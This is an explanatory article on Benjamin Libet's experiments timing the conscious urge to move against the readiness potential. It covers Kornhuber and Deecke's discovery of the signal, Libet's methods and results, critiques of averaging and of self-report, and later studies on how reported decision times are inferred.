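# Libet's experiments on the timing of conscious decisions, and whether any mind has a separate decider

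## Voluntary movement, the readiness potential and the question at issue

Between 1982 and 1985, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published a group of experiments on when people become aware of deciding to move. Volunteers flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported when they had first felt the urge. On average, a slow brain signal called the readiness potential (RP) began about a third of a second before the reported time. Many neuroscientists and journalists took this to show that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision. Critics have disputed nearly every step of that inference.

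The finding seems to contradict what *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes as the common view, that a person consciously intends to move and then the brain issues the command. Behind the dispute over timing is the broader question of whether a person contains a decider, meaning something that is separate from the processes that produce an action and starts them. The readiness potential was discovered almost twenty years before Libet's work on it, and its two discoverers drew a very different conclusion from it.

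### Recording the brain and the muscle

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are on the order of microvolts (µV), or millionths of a volt. EEG can time activity to within milliseconds but locates it poorly, because each electrode registers the summed activity of a great many nerve cells. Electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of a muscle. Electrodes on the forearm register the burst of activity as the muscle contracts, which gives researchers an objective time for the start of a movement.

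By the early 1960s researchers could already extract a weak brain signal from EEG if they controlled its cause. They gave a person the same stimulus many times, cut out the stretch of recording that followed each one, and averaged the stretches. Activity that always follows the stimulus at the same delay survives the averaging, and unrelated activity mostly cancels. The method does not carry over easily to movements people start themselves, because the relevant activity comes before the movement and nobody knows in advance when the movement will occur.

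Hans Helmut Kornhuber, then chief physician at the neurological clinic in Freiburg, and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke took up the problem over lunch in a restaurant garden in the spring of 1964. Kornhuber and Deecke (1989) recall in *Readiness for Movement* that they were frustrated with a science that studied only the passive brain, and wanted to investigate the will. Kornhuber's way round the timing problem was to store the EEG and the EMG together on magnetic tape and play the tape backwards. The start of the muscle's activity could then serve as the trigger, and the computer could average back from there. Their recorder had no reverse playback, so, according to Deecke in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, they took the reels off, turned them round and put them back on.

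Back-averaging, as the technique came to be known, reduces the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of roughly ten cycles a second that was the largest source of interference in the recordings. If a wave of amplitude *A* is at a random point in its cycle each time the person moves, averaging over *N* movements leaves a ripple of about 0.89 × *A*/√*N*, while a signal that accompanies every movement keeps its full size. Kornhuber and Deecke (1965), in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen*, describe a volunteer with an alpha rhythm of 55 µV. Averaging over 200 movements should have reduced it to 3.4 µV, and they measured 3.6 µV. The readiness potential is only 10 to 15 µV high, so the alpha rhythm hides it in a single recording, but it shows clearly in an average of 200.

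The same figures also show that the moment of movement had no fixed relation to the alpha rhythm. If people had tended to move at a particular point in the alpha cycle, the waves would have added up instead of cancelling.

The method yields only one curve for a whole session. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, put the signal at about a tenth of the strength of the noise and note that researchers have needed to average more than 30 movements to see it. Computer models have cast doubt on whether a ramp like the averaged one precedes each single movement.

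### What the 1965 experiments found

Twelve healthy students took part in 94 experiments, each with 100 to 500 movements. They pressed a key, squeezed a rubber ball, pulled a string by bending the wrist, or pressed a key with the big toe. They were told to move at irregular intervals and of their own accord. In most runs they left more than 15 seconds between movements, and in some more than 25, so that the electrical activity after one movement would not overlap with the build-up to the next.

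A slow negative shift regularly preceded the movements. "Negative" refers only to electrical polarity, which Deecke explains as a sign that the underlying cortex is active. The shift began on average 1 to 1.5 seconds before muscle activity, but this lead time ranged from 0.4 to 4 seconds across experiments and was shorter when the movements followed each other closely. Kornhuber and Deecke also pointed out that their equipment distorted slow shifts somewhat. The onset of the readiness potential was therefore never a precise measurement, even in the paper that introduced it, and every later argument about the order of events depends on it.

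Several controls tied the shift to self-initiated movement. When the computer averaged stretches of tape around random moments, the result was close to flat. The experimenters also moved the students' hands for them, by closing the fist or pulling a cord fixed to the fingertips. Usually no shift preceded these passive movements. But a small negative shift could build up if the pulls came in a steady rhythm and the student was mentally engaged, so anticipation alone can evidently produce something similar.

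In active movements too, the potential was larger when students said they were concentrating and smaller when they were tired or indifferent, even though the movement was the same. This makes it hard to regard the potential as a plain motor command.

Artefacts complicated the two men's recordings. People tend to blink as they move a hand, and the blink adds its own voltage. Wobbling electrodes also misled them at first. In 1964 they reported a positive shift before the movement, which they withdrew in their 1965 paper. The slow negative ramp remained after these checks, and Schurger and colleagues call it highly replicable in data averaged over several people.

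The choice of name bears on the later controversy. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had just described an "expectancy wave", a similar negative shift between a warning stimulus and a second stimulus to which the person must respond. Kornhuber and Deecke rejected "expectancy" for their own signal because the students were not expecting anything. They chose *Bereitschaft*, readiness, because the electrical process seemed to belong to the brain processes that appear in consciousness as a readiness to act. This was a guess about experience, since they had not asked the students when, or whether, they felt ready.

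### The supplementary motor area

Later work located the source of the signal more precisely. According to *Time to Move Again*, the early part of the readiness potential probably comes from the supplementary motor area (SMA) and its neighbours, and is much the same on both sides of the head. The SMA is a region of cortex on the inner face of each frontal lobe, where the two hemispheres lie against each other, in front of the primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles more directly. From about 400 milliseconds before the movement, activity from the motor cortex on the side opposite the moving limb overlaps the early part. Researchers isolate this one-sided activity by subtracting one side's recording from the other's, and call the result the lateralised readiness potential (LRP). The 1965 curves had already shown the asymmetry, with the potential on the same side as the moving hand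 reaching only 75% of its size on the opposite side.

Magnetic recordings should also pick up this build-up, but early attempts in healthy people did not consistently detect it in the SMA. Deecke attributes this to the left and right SMAs facing each other, so that their magnetic fields cancel. In 1991 his group recorded from a patient whose right SMA a stroke had destroyed. With no opposing field to cancel it, activity in the left SMA showed up about 1.2 seconds before the patient moved the right thumb. A single patient is weak evidence, but whole-head recordings from six healthy people in 2000 showed the same order, with the SMA active first and the motor cortex joining about half a second before the movement.

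The SMA can be active without a movement following. In a 2008 imaging study that Deecke describes, the SMA was active both when people moved and when they only imagined moving, while the primary motor cortex was active only when they moved. A slow build-up is also not unique to human deliberation, since Schurger and colleagues list recordings of one in monkeys, rodents, fish and crayfish.

### Why a lead of one second raised a question

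A second is a long time in the control of movement, since someone waiting for a sound can respond to it within about 200 milliseconds. If a conscious intention starts the whole preparation, then a person who flicks a finger on a whim should be aware of intending it for at least a second beforehand, and a whim does not usually feel like that. Alternatively, preparation may start without awareness, which comes later. The neurophysiologist John Eccles wrote in 1973 that the Freiburg work gave a partial answer to the question of what happens in the brain while someone is deciding to act. Libet set out to measure when the person felt the decision, which nobody had yet done.

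Deecke thinks the question places the decision too late. In his view, the volunteers decided before the experiment began, when they heard the instructions and agreed to them, and the repeated finger movements only carry out that decision. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the conscious intention to move the finger existed before the potential started, and that only the awareness of the exact moment comes late.

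Philosophers call an intention to do something later, such as phoning a friend tomorrow, a distal intention, and an intention to do it now a proximal intention. The objection is right that the participants had a conscious distal intention. But agreeing to flex a finger from time to time over the next hour leaves open when each movement will happen. Libet's experiments are about what settles that timing, which is much narrower than "the decision" in the everyday sense.

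### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of these experiments often slide between three claims:

- Timing: brain activity leading to the action begins before the person is aware of intending it.
- Idle intention: the conscious intention does not cause the action.
- No separate decider: nothing that decides exists apart from the brain's own activity.

An example from Triggiani and colleagues helps separate them. A man lives midway between San Diego and San Francisco. Friends in both cities are giving parties at the same hour, and he wants to go to both. He thinks it over, decides on San Diego and starts making travel plans.

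Suppose a recording of his brain had shown activity favouring San Diego some seconds before he noticed that he had made up his mind. The timing claim would be true of him, but his conscious decision could still be what started his travel plans, because a cause can have earlier causes of its own. Before he made that decision, his two competing wants had left him at home with no ticket.

The inference from timing that a conscious intention plays no causal role relies on the principle that causes come before their effects, as *Volition and the Brain* explains in its account of Libet's reasoning. By this principle, as Schurger and colleagues observe, an act of will that comes after the readiness potential has begun cannot have caused it to begin. But the movement comes later still, so the principle allows the conscious intention to be one of the movement's causes.

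If everything in the man's deliberation, including the moment he consciously settles the matter, is activity in his brain, then no separate decider exists. His conscious decision still affects what he does as much as before, since without that brain activity he would not have bought the ticket. On this view, asking whether he or his brain chose San Diego treats one event as two.

Timing alone would not refute a separate decider either. If the decider could act without the person's awareness, it could act before the readiness potential begins, and comparing the potential with a reported feeling would not reveal it. The timing claim challenges only the version in which the decider is conscious from the outset and starts the brain's preparation itself.

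Some researchers treat intentions as conscious by definition, so an intention and the awareness of it begin together. Triggiani and colleagues distinguish the two, since an intention may be a brain state that is already affecting behavior before the person notices it. Drivers, for example, signal a left turn on purpose, often without a conscious intention they could report. If intentions can exist unnoticed, late awareness would show that people are slow to notice their intentions, which could still cause their movements. Anyone defending the idle-intention claim therefore has to specify whether the intention or the awareness of it is idle.

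### Determinism, compatibilism and epiphenomenalism

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain processes produce conscious experiences but those experiences have no effects.

The readiness potential does not test determinism, because a brain process with random events in it could precede awareness just as a fully determined one could. Epiphenomenalism extends the claim that conscious intentions do not cause actions to all of conscious life, so findings about the few hundred milliseconds before a finger movement could at most illustrate it. A compatibilist can accept both the timing claim and the absence of a separate decider and still believe that people have free will. The findings are more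 awkward for agent-causation, the view that a free action must begin with an agent whom nothing causes to act.

Kornhuber and Deecke were convinced from the start that people have a will of their own, and the experiments did not change their minds. Deecke holds that unconscious processes are the basis of freedom and do not diminish it, and that consciousness is not an epiphenomenon. To support the second claim, he cites the clinical observation that patients can partly compensate for a brain injury, but only once they regain consciousness. An epiphenomenalist could reply that the brain processes that produce consciousness return with it, and that these processes alone could produce the compensation.

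## Libet's experiments of 1982 to 1985

The Freiburg students made up to 500 movements in an experiment and could have planned each one a little in advance. To compare the readiness potential with the moment of deciding, Libet's group needed movements that people made on a whim. They first had to establish that the potential precedes such movements. A 1982 paper, later reprinted as Libet, Wright and Gleason (1993), *Readiness-Potentials Preceding Unrestricted 'spontaneous' vs. Pre-Planned Voluntary Acts*, showed that it appeared even before movements that the volunteers described as spontaneous and capricious.

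The experiment on awareness followed a year later. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recorded brain activity and collected reports of wanting to move. They had to take both measurements during the same movements because the onset of the RP varies considerably from one series of movements to the next, even on the same day.

### The revolving spot

Six right-handed college students took part. One of them had poor EEG recordings and very small readiness potentials, which ruled out most of her data, so the results come from the other five. Each student had one or two half-days of training and then came for six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

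Each student reclined in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. After a warning tone, the student had a few seconds to relax, blink and look at the centre of the screen. A spot of light then began to circle near the edge, starting from twelve o'clock and completing a turn every 2.56 seconds. The dial had 60 divisions, like an ordinary clock face, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms) of real time. The student kept looking at the centre and did not follow the spot.

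The students waited for the spot to complete one full turn and then, whenever they felt like it, quickly and abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. The researchers told them "to let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning or concentrating on when to act. The second group of three students always heard this instruction, but the first group heard it only in the later sessions.

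Blinks disturb the EEG, so the students tried not to blink while the spot was moving. But a growing need to blink might have made them move just to end the trial. The researchers therefore let them blink if they had to, as long as they then waited at least one more full turn of the spot before moving.

Each series consisted of 40 movements. An EMG recording from the forearm marked the start of each movement. Times below are relative to that start, with negative values for anything earlier. A computer averaged the 40 stretches of EEG, each starting 1.4 seconds before the movement. In one series the measured onset of the RP was −1,400 ms, the start of this window, so the true onset may have been earlier.

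### What the students had to report

In some series the students reported W, the time they first became aware of "wanting" to make the movement. The researchers also described this experience as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge". These words differ in meaning, since a person can feel an urge to scratch and decide against it. Most of the later debate is about decisions, but the students were mainly timing something closer to an urge.

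The researchers asked the students to report when the urge first appeared. They added that no answer could be right or wrong, and that the students should recall the moment afterwards instead of worrying about the task in advance. The students said they could easily tell this urge apart from a vaguer plan to move soon, and from the occasional urge they did not act on.

Two other kinds of series served as checks. In M series, the students moved in the same way but reported when they had actually moved. In S series, they did not move. A faint electrical pulse stimulated the back of the right hand at an unpredictable moment, and they reported when they had felt it. The researchers knew when each pulse occurred, so they could measure the error in each student's reports. They also used such pulses for training, telling the students the actual times so that the students could improve.

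After each series of movements, the researchers asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, without an urge beforehand. Three of the five students reported such movements, each in one series and usually only a few. Libet and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggested that the students felt free to report having no urge and were not inventing urges to satisfy the instructions. But the surprises are also a problem for the view that a conscious urge must come before every voluntary movement. Either these students moved without an urge, or they had one and forgot it within seconds. If they forgot, memory for urges is less reliable than the method requires.

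### Two ways of reading the clock

The students reported in one of two ways, which alternated between sessions. With the absolute method, they named the spot's position on the dial when the urge appeared. With the order method, the spot stopped somewhere on the dial after the movement, and the students said whether its position when they became aware of the urge was earlier than the stopping position, later, or the same.

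The spot kept circling for 500 to 800 ms after the movement and then, in the order method, jumped to one of 40 resting positions, so that where it stopped would not reveal when the movement had happened. The positions were 15 ms apart and covered a range of 600 ms, which the researchers set for each student based on earlier reports.

A mean W time then comes from counting answers. In the example that Libet and colleagues work through, the resting positions for a student called S.B. ran from 400 ms before the movement to 200 ms after it. S.B. answered "W first" 19 times and "together" 8 times, and one report was missing. A "W first" counts as one point and a "together" as half a point. The missing report also counts as half a point, because the researchers judged that S.B. was equally likely to have answered "W first" or not at that position. The total is 23.5 points. The formula subtracts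 half a point and multiplies by the 15 ms between positions:

W = 200 − 15 × (19 + 8/2 + 1/2 − 1/2) = 200 − 15 × 23 = −145 ms

An ideal case shows why this works. If S.B. always felt the urge at exactly the same moment and judged perfectly, S.B. would answer "W first" for every resting position later than that moment, and for no others. The number of "W first" answers is the number of steps to count back from the latest position. Subtracting 0.5 from that number puts the estimate midway between the earliest position that got a "W first" and the one before it.

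In S.B.'s next session, the absolute method gave a mean W of −90 ms, but across all the students the two methods did not differ consistently. Difficulty in reading the dial therefore probably did not produce the main result. Both methods could still share an error, since each required the students to match an inner event to a moving light.

### The reported times

Over all the series, W averaged −204 ms, M −86 ms and S −47 ms. So on average the students reported wanting to move about a fifth of a second before the muscle became active, and more than a tenth of a second before the time they gave for moving. The mean W for a single series varied widely, from −54 to −422 ms.

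S shows that the students typically timed the pulse 47 ms before it happened. Nobody can feel a pulse before it arrives, so this is an error in matching the sensation to the clock. Libet and colleagues reasoned that a student who times a pulse too early probably times an urge too early by about the same amount. They corrected W by subtracting S from it, which moves the average from about −200 to about −150 ms. This later time widens the gap between the start of the RP and the urge.

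For one student, B.D., the correction moved the urge earlier instead of later, because B.D. reported the pulses late, by as much as 135 ms in the first session. B.D.'s mean W in that session was −225 ms, or −360 ms after correction. When the researchers inspected the curve by eye, they judged that the RP began at −400 ms, only 40 ms before the corrected urge. By their second measure of onset, which used the area under the curve, the RP began at −295 ms, 65 ms after the corrected urge. One session from one student does not overturn the overall pattern, but it shows how much the order of events can depend on the choice of measure. The correction also assumes that people misjudge the timing of an urge in the same way as that of a touch, which the experiment did not test.

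Surprisingly, the M reports came about 40 ms before the muscle became active, even after correction, so the students seemed to feel themselves move before they did. Sensations from the moving hand could not explain this. Libet and colleagues suggested that the feeling of moving arises from the brain's outgoing command to the muscle. But 40 ms is less than one division on the dial, and the S series had produced errors of a similar size, so the finding is a weak basis for any theory about the sense of movement.

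The order of the series also seemed to affect the reports. W averaged −240 ms in sessions where the students had done the M series first, and −191 ms where they had done the W series first. This difference of about 50 ms was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers pointed out that it is small compared with a gap of several hundred milliseconds. Still, it suggests that a student's recent experience can influence the reported time of an urge.

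### Three types of readiness potential

Libet and colleagues sorted the averaged recordings into three types by the shape of the curve and when its main negative shift began. Type I curves rise slowly, like a ramp, and come from series in which the students recalled planning at least some of the 40 movements in advance. Types II and III come from series in which the students said that every movement was spontaneous, with the urge appearing "out of nowhere". Type II curves start later than type I and rise more abruptly, and type III curves start later still.

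The researchers determined the onset of the main shift by eye, and a second investigator checked it independently. They also calculated an onset from the area under the curve, choosing the point that left 90% of that area between it and the movement. The table gives both results, in milliseconds.

| Type of RP | Series | Planning recalled | Onset by eye | Mean W | Gap, onset by eye | Gap, onset by area |
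|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12 | In some movements | −1,025 | −233 | 825 | 522 |
| II | 20 | None | −535 | −192 | 343 | 333 |
| III | 5 | None | −270 | −183 | 87 | 334 |

The gap of 825 ms for type I does not match the other figures in its row, since 1,025 minus 233 is 792. The twelve onsets that Libet and colleagues list average about 1,058 ms, which gives a gap of 825 ms, so the published average onset is probably an error.

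The famous figure of a third of a second comes from the type II series. Libet and colleagues gave these series the most weight because the students had reported no planning. They thought the early shift in type I reflects a general preparation to act, which could occur whether or not a person is free to choose the moment. They proposed that the type II shift reflects the process that initiates a free and spontaneous movement.

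The gap is larger in type I, but harder to interpret. A student who has already thought "I'll go in a moment" has some conscious intention before the specific urge, so an early start to the RP need not be unconscious in origin. Libet and colleagues replied that the students reported planning only a minority of the movements in these series. This only partly answers the objection, because the recording is an average of all 40 movements and the planned ones contribute to its early part.

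For type III, the gap depends heavily on how the onset is defined. It is 87 ms when the onset is judged by eye, which is not much larger than the errors in the S series, and 334 ms when it is measured by area, almost the same as for type II. The results differ because only the area measure includes a low, irregular negativity that often came before the main shift. Libet and colleagues saw no reason to exclude this early activity from the RP, but they could not show that it was related to the coming movement.

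The types were also unevenly distributed among the students. B.D. never produced a type I curve, and all five type III series came from B.D. and one other student. A study of only five people cannot separate the effect of spontaneity from individual differences in the brain or in how each person did the task. Because the researchers used onset time to define the types, the types' average onsets also differ partly by definition.

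### An average compared with an average

Back-averaging causes the most serious limitation. Each series yielded 40 W reports but only one brain curve, so the researchers could compare the average report only with the onset of the average curve. For the same reason, they could not calculate how much the onset varied from movement to movement, or rigorously calculate the statistical significance of the gap.

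This matters because an averaged curve starts to rise when the earliest preparations begin, which can be well before preparation typically begins. For example, if the brain's preparation began anywhere from 550 to 50 ms before movement, the averaged curve would start to rise at about −550 ms, even though the typical preparation started at −300 ms. If the urges came at around −200 ms, the averaged data would show a gap of 350 ms, although the usual gap was 100 ms and the urge could sometimes have come before the preparation.

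Libet and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answered that a few unusually early preparations should appear in only some series, yet the averaged RP began before the mean W in all 37. The type II curve also rises abruptly, which a few early preparations could not produce. Individual W reports were also almost never earlier than the averaged onset. In 26 of the 36 series they examined, no reports were earlier, and in eight others, between one and three were. The clearest exception was a type III series in which 17 of the 40 reported urges came before the main shift.

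These answers deal well with the idea that a few stray movements distorted the average, but less well with a broad spread of onsets in every series, as in the illustration. Such a spread would make the averaged RP start before W every time, and before most individual W reports. Only the abrupt rise of the type II curves is evidence against such a spread. Libet and colleagues objected that a critic would have to assume specially biased distributions without evidence. But they had not measured single onsets, so their own assumption that the onsets cluster near the averaged one was also unsupported.

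Libet and colleagues also considered an alternative that became influential decades later. Perhaps activity in the brain fluctuates at random, and the brain "decides" only when this activity reaches a threshold. If people felt the urge at that moment, there would be no gap between the decision and their awareness of it. They answered that something must still push the fluctuations consistently towards the threshold, and that this push must begin when the averaged RP does. They thought the proposal merely divided the unconscious initiation into two stages. Their answer holds only if random fluctuations cannot produce an averaged build-up without such a push.

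### From the onset of the RP to unconscious initiation

The experiment measured voltages and reported clock positions. To get from these to the conclusion that the brain initiates a voluntary act unconsciously, Libet needed several further premises, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Before each single movement, a brain process begins at about the time when the averaged RP does. Testing this requires recordings clear enough to show the build-up before individual movements, or a way of working out which single events could add up to the observed average.
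2. This process is what initiates the movement. If it does, it should be absent or different when people do not move, and interfering with it should prevent or delay the movement. If the RP instead reflects anticipation or a general readiness, it could begin early without anything having been decided.
3. The students became aware of the urge at about the time they reported. No one else can observe the urge, but researchers can change details that should make no difference to it, such as the clock or events after the movement, and see how far the reports shift.
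4. No earlier conscious intention initiated the process. Researchers could interrupt people at random moments before they move and ask what they are intending, which leaves less time for an intention to slip from memory.
5. A cause cannot come after its effect, which the experiment takes for granted.

If all five are true, the conscious urge did not start the process that led to the movement. Drawing a conclusion about voluntary action in general also requires assuming that flexing a wrist for no reason is a fair example of it. Libet and colleagues extended their result to other spontaneous acts performed without deliberation. They defended the task by arguing that when a movement has no wider meaning, no outside influence determines when it happens. But that lack of meaning makes the task a doubtful model for choices that people make for reasons. Testing the assumption would require making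 the same comparison for choices that matter to the person.

The premise that the RP reflects the initiation of the movement has the least support in the 1983 data. The researchers averaged the recordings backwards from the muscle's activity, so the average included only movements that took place. The students also described urges that they let pass before waiting for another, but no recording shows what their brains were doing during those urges. A similar build-up may often occur without a movement following, in which case its onset could hardly be the moment the brain decides to move.

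Libet and colleagues themselves admitted that they could not exclude an earlier phase of the conscious urge that leaves no memory, and said that nobody could directly test the idea at the time. But they pointed out that the students had to remember only where the spot was when the urge appeared, and could often describe the urge as well. Both points concern the phase that the students noticed, so they do not rule out an earlier one.

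Libet and colleagues drew a more careful conclusion than many later accounts suggest. They wrote that the brain "evidently 'decides'" to start the act, or at least to get ready to start it, before the person is aware of a decision. Getting ready is a much weaker claim than deciding, because a brain that is preparing a movement may still not make it. The timing data support the weaker claim at least as well as the stronger one. They used "unconscious" only to mean that a process does not appear in conscious experience, not to suggest hidden motives.

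They also connected the delay to a theory Libet had put forward in 1965. In earlier experiments on sensation, Libet had found that activity in the cortex must continue for up to half a second or more before a person consciously feels anything. If the same applies to intentions, unconscious brain activity will always precede a conscious urge, because the urge takes time to form. But then the activity before W might be the early part of the urge, and the result would not show that the brain had decided on its own and the person had learned of it afterwards.

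### The 1985 article and its critics

In 1985 Libet presented the findings in a long article, published with about twenty replies from other researchers. In his rounded figures for spontaneous movements, the RP begins at about −550 ms and the urge appears at about −200 ms. The gap is about 350 ms, or about 400 ms after correcting for errors in timing the skin pulse.

In the article, Libet explained more fully than in the 1983 paper what conscious will might still do. He argued that a person can veto the movement during the interval of about 150 ms between the corrected time of the urge and the movement. On this account, conscious will controls the outcome of spontaneous acts by letting some intentions proceed and stopping others, but it does not initiate the acts.

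Libet also mentioned a second possibility, that unconscious preparation never leads to a movement unless a conscious trigger follows. If people have only a veto, a prepared movement goes ahead unless they consciously stop it, whereas a necessary trigger would make a conscious event one of the causes of every such movement. The timing data are compatible with both accounts, and in both, conscious intention can affect whether the movement happens. The surprise movements are evidence against a necessary trigger, if the students remembered them correctly.

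Several of the replies were about measurement. The psychologist Gary Rollman argued that sensory events are inaccurate time markers because the time they take to reach awareness varies. This affects both the light that the students watched and the pulse that the researchers used for calibration. The S series gives a rough idea of how large these errors are. Errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of 350 ms, but they could easily explain the 87 ms gap in type III.

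Another commentator, John Stamm, compared the situation to the uncertainty principle in physics, where measuring something can disturb it. Some of the students had said that they were "watching for" the urge during W series, and that M series felt different. In the 1983 data, the RP had a similar shape and onset in both kinds of series, and also when the students did not have to report anything, so watching for an urge did not noticeably change the brain signal. It may still have changed the urge, or even created an experience that people do not have when they move without monitoring themselves.

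John Eccles, who believed that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, proposed that activity in the cortex influences when people form voluntary intentions. If people tend to form an intention when this activity happens to be high, averaging the activity recorded before their movements would show a rise, even if the rise did not initiate anything. Conscious intention could then still initiate the movements. People who reject Eccles's view of the mind can still take this proposal seriously. It resembles the threshold idea that Libet and colleagues had considered in 1983, and it also challenges the inference that activity preceding a movement initiates it.

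Robert Doty, a neurophysiologist, also objected to the veto, asking whether one so late could be informed. The worry is that 150 ms leaves very little time to weigh a reason. Libet's own theory of conscious experience makes this worse, because it implies that a conscious decision to stop should also need a few hundred milliseconds of unconscious activity.

Libet (1985), in *Theory and evidence relating cerebral processes to conscious will*, replied to the commentators together and stood by his main conclusion. The studies he cited included one of people performing a simple task without the normal sense of movement in a limb and another of experimentally induced phantom limbs. Such cases bear on whether people need signals from their muscles to feel that they are moving, a need the early M reports had already called into question.

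The psychologist Michael Rugg asked whether people can observe the origins of *any* mental process through introspection. When someone recalls a name or sees the solution to a puzzle, they are usually conscious of the result but not of the process that produced it. If intentions are similar, they should be expected to begin unconsciously. This would not undermine a person's control over a movement any more than the unconscious processes behind memory undermine the claim that the person remembered the name.

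## Studies of when people report deciding

Libet's conclusion depends on how accurately people report W. Some researchers have tested this by changing something that should not affect the urge and seeing whether W shifted. Others have dropped the clock and stopped people at random moments to ask whether they were about to act. The clock studies suggest that people partly work out W after the event. The interruption studies often find signs of an intention a second or more before the movement, but their results conflict on whether those signs are related to the readiness potential.

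### Events after the movement

If W came directly from the experience of an urge, nothing that happens after the movement should affect it. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, using a magnetic pulse from a coil on the scalp to briefly disturb the pre-SMA, the area of cortex just in front of the SMA. Volunteers made a simple spontaneous movement, and the pulse came either immediately afterwards or 200 ms later. The pulse moved W earlier and the reported time of the movement later, and the effect was similar in size at both delays. The effect did not occur when the pulse came too late or at another site on the head.

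Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, misled people about when they had moved by playing a beep 5 to 60 ms after each response, as if it marked the response. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, the reported decision came after the muscles had started the response. Because the beep came after the decision, it must have changed the report and not the time of the decision.

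In Banks and Isham's second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When the video was delayed by 120 ms, they reported deciding 44 ms later than they did without the delay. Banks and Isham concluded that people mostly infer the time of a decision from the apparent time of the response, and that any perception of an earlier brain event has at most a small influence.

In both studies, later events affected W, but the results do not support the same mechanism. If people simply placed the decision a little before the apparent movement, the two reported times should shift together, but magnetic stimulation moved them apart. Lau, Rogers and Passingham instead proposed that people estimate when each event happened by combining several noisy cues, which could include some trace of the urge.

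People also seem to learn how far back in time to place an action. In *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions from their consequences*, Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017) analysed data from 56 students who pressed a key while watching a Libet clock. A tone followed immediately in half of the 80 trials and after 500 ms in the other half. On average, the students placed the key press 11 ms too early when the tone was immediate and 81 ms too late when it was delayed, so the delay moved the reported time by 92 ms. Without a tone, they placed it 8 ms too early.

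In a second experiment, the students timed their decisions instead, and the delay of the tone affected these reports too. In both experiments, the students gradually adjusted their estimates over the session, which they would not have needed to do if they had perceived the moment of deciding directly.

*Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* (Kong, Barlerin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in 25 people who watched the clock in a virtual-reality headset. When a tone followed the key press by 250 ms, the participants gave later times for both their decisions and their key presses than when there was no tone.

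A cue from the movement itself may work in the same way. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a paralysed man who moved his hand using a brain implant and electrical stimulation of his muscles. The times he reported for intending and moving shifted towards each other, more than the times he reported for a movement and its effect. But this was only one man, and controlling movements through an implant may have exaggerated the shift.

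Later events can even change what people think they chose. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) asked people to quickly choose one of several options before a randomly picked option stood out. When it stood out soon after people felt they had chosen, they reported having chosen it more often than expected by chance. They felt they had chosen before the option stood out, although the choice they reported partly depended on which option it was.

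### Practice, instructions and differences between people

W also depends on what people have practised. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) discusses a 2017 study in which Dominik and colleagues found that people gave earlier W times after they had experience reporting M, the time of the movement itself. This is probably because people who have just been timing their movements assume that they must want to move before they move, and so report an earlier time for the wanting. The finding lends credibility to a similar difference of about 50 ms among Libet's students, which was of borderline significance.

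Lush and Dienes also report that, in their own study, W times varied with how strongly people respond to hypnotic suggestion. The most responsive group gave the latest times, on average after the movement, and the least responsive group gave the earliest. In the same study, experienced mindfulness meditators gave earlier W times than non-meditators.

Lush and Dienes explain this through metacognition, a person's awareness of their own mental states. Meditators practise noticing their intentions. According to the theory, a highly hypnotisable person can intentionally raise an arm while sincerely experiencing the movement as involuntary, and so may generally have poorer access to intentions. Alternatively, the groups might differ only in how they estimate the time, since a meditator may expect to notice an urge early and so report an earlier time. Either way, an average W of −200 ms reflects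 who took part as well as how the brain prepares movements.

Not everything a person feels affects W. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (2025), Shum, Galang and Brass had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds before blocks of the clock task, to numb the hand. W averaged −76 ms after people cooled the right hand (which pressed the key), −67 ms after they cooled the left, and −77 ms after they held the right in warm water. The W times were about 17 times more likely if the water made no difference than if it did.

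This result does not conflict with the delayed-beep result. Shum and colleagues tested whether signals from the hand help determine when people decide to move, and numbness gives people no reason to think they moved at a different time. The cooling may also have been too mild, and pain could have sped people up while numbness slowed them down.

Shum and colleagues measured W from the key press, whereas Libet measured it from the start of muscle activity, which comes earlier. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, the muscle usually became active less than 100 ms before the key press. If the same was true in Shum and colleagues' study, people placed their intentions at about the time their muscles became active, well over 100 ms later than Libet's students did. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because Shum and colleagues told people to move immediately after deciding.

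Asking people to report W may also change the brain signal that researchers compare it with. Kong and colleagues found that, when no tone followed the key press, the early RP was larger if people had to report their decision than if they had to report the press. *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (Lau, Rogers and Passingham, 2006) also mentions earlier work in which the pre-SMA became more active when people timed their intentions. These findings support John Stamm's objection that watching for an urge may disturb it. Libet saw no such difference in the RP, but with only five students he could easily have missed a modest one.

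If W, the reported time of the urge to move, reflected the process behind the readiness potential (RP), W and the onset of the RP should also vary together. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) cites several studies that found no correlation between them, including Bredikhin and colleagues (2023). The urge could still depend on other brain activity, such as the late preparation to move one hand.

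### How much error Libet's conclusion can absorb

People would have to report their urges about 350 ms too late for reporting errors to explain the whole gap Libet found between the RP and W. The shifts described above are much smaller: 44 ms for the delayed video, about 50 ms for the order of tasks, and 92 ms for the reported time of a key press when the tone came half a second late. Together they come to less than 200 ms, and that total includes the shift caused by a misleading tone, which Libet's students didn't hear.

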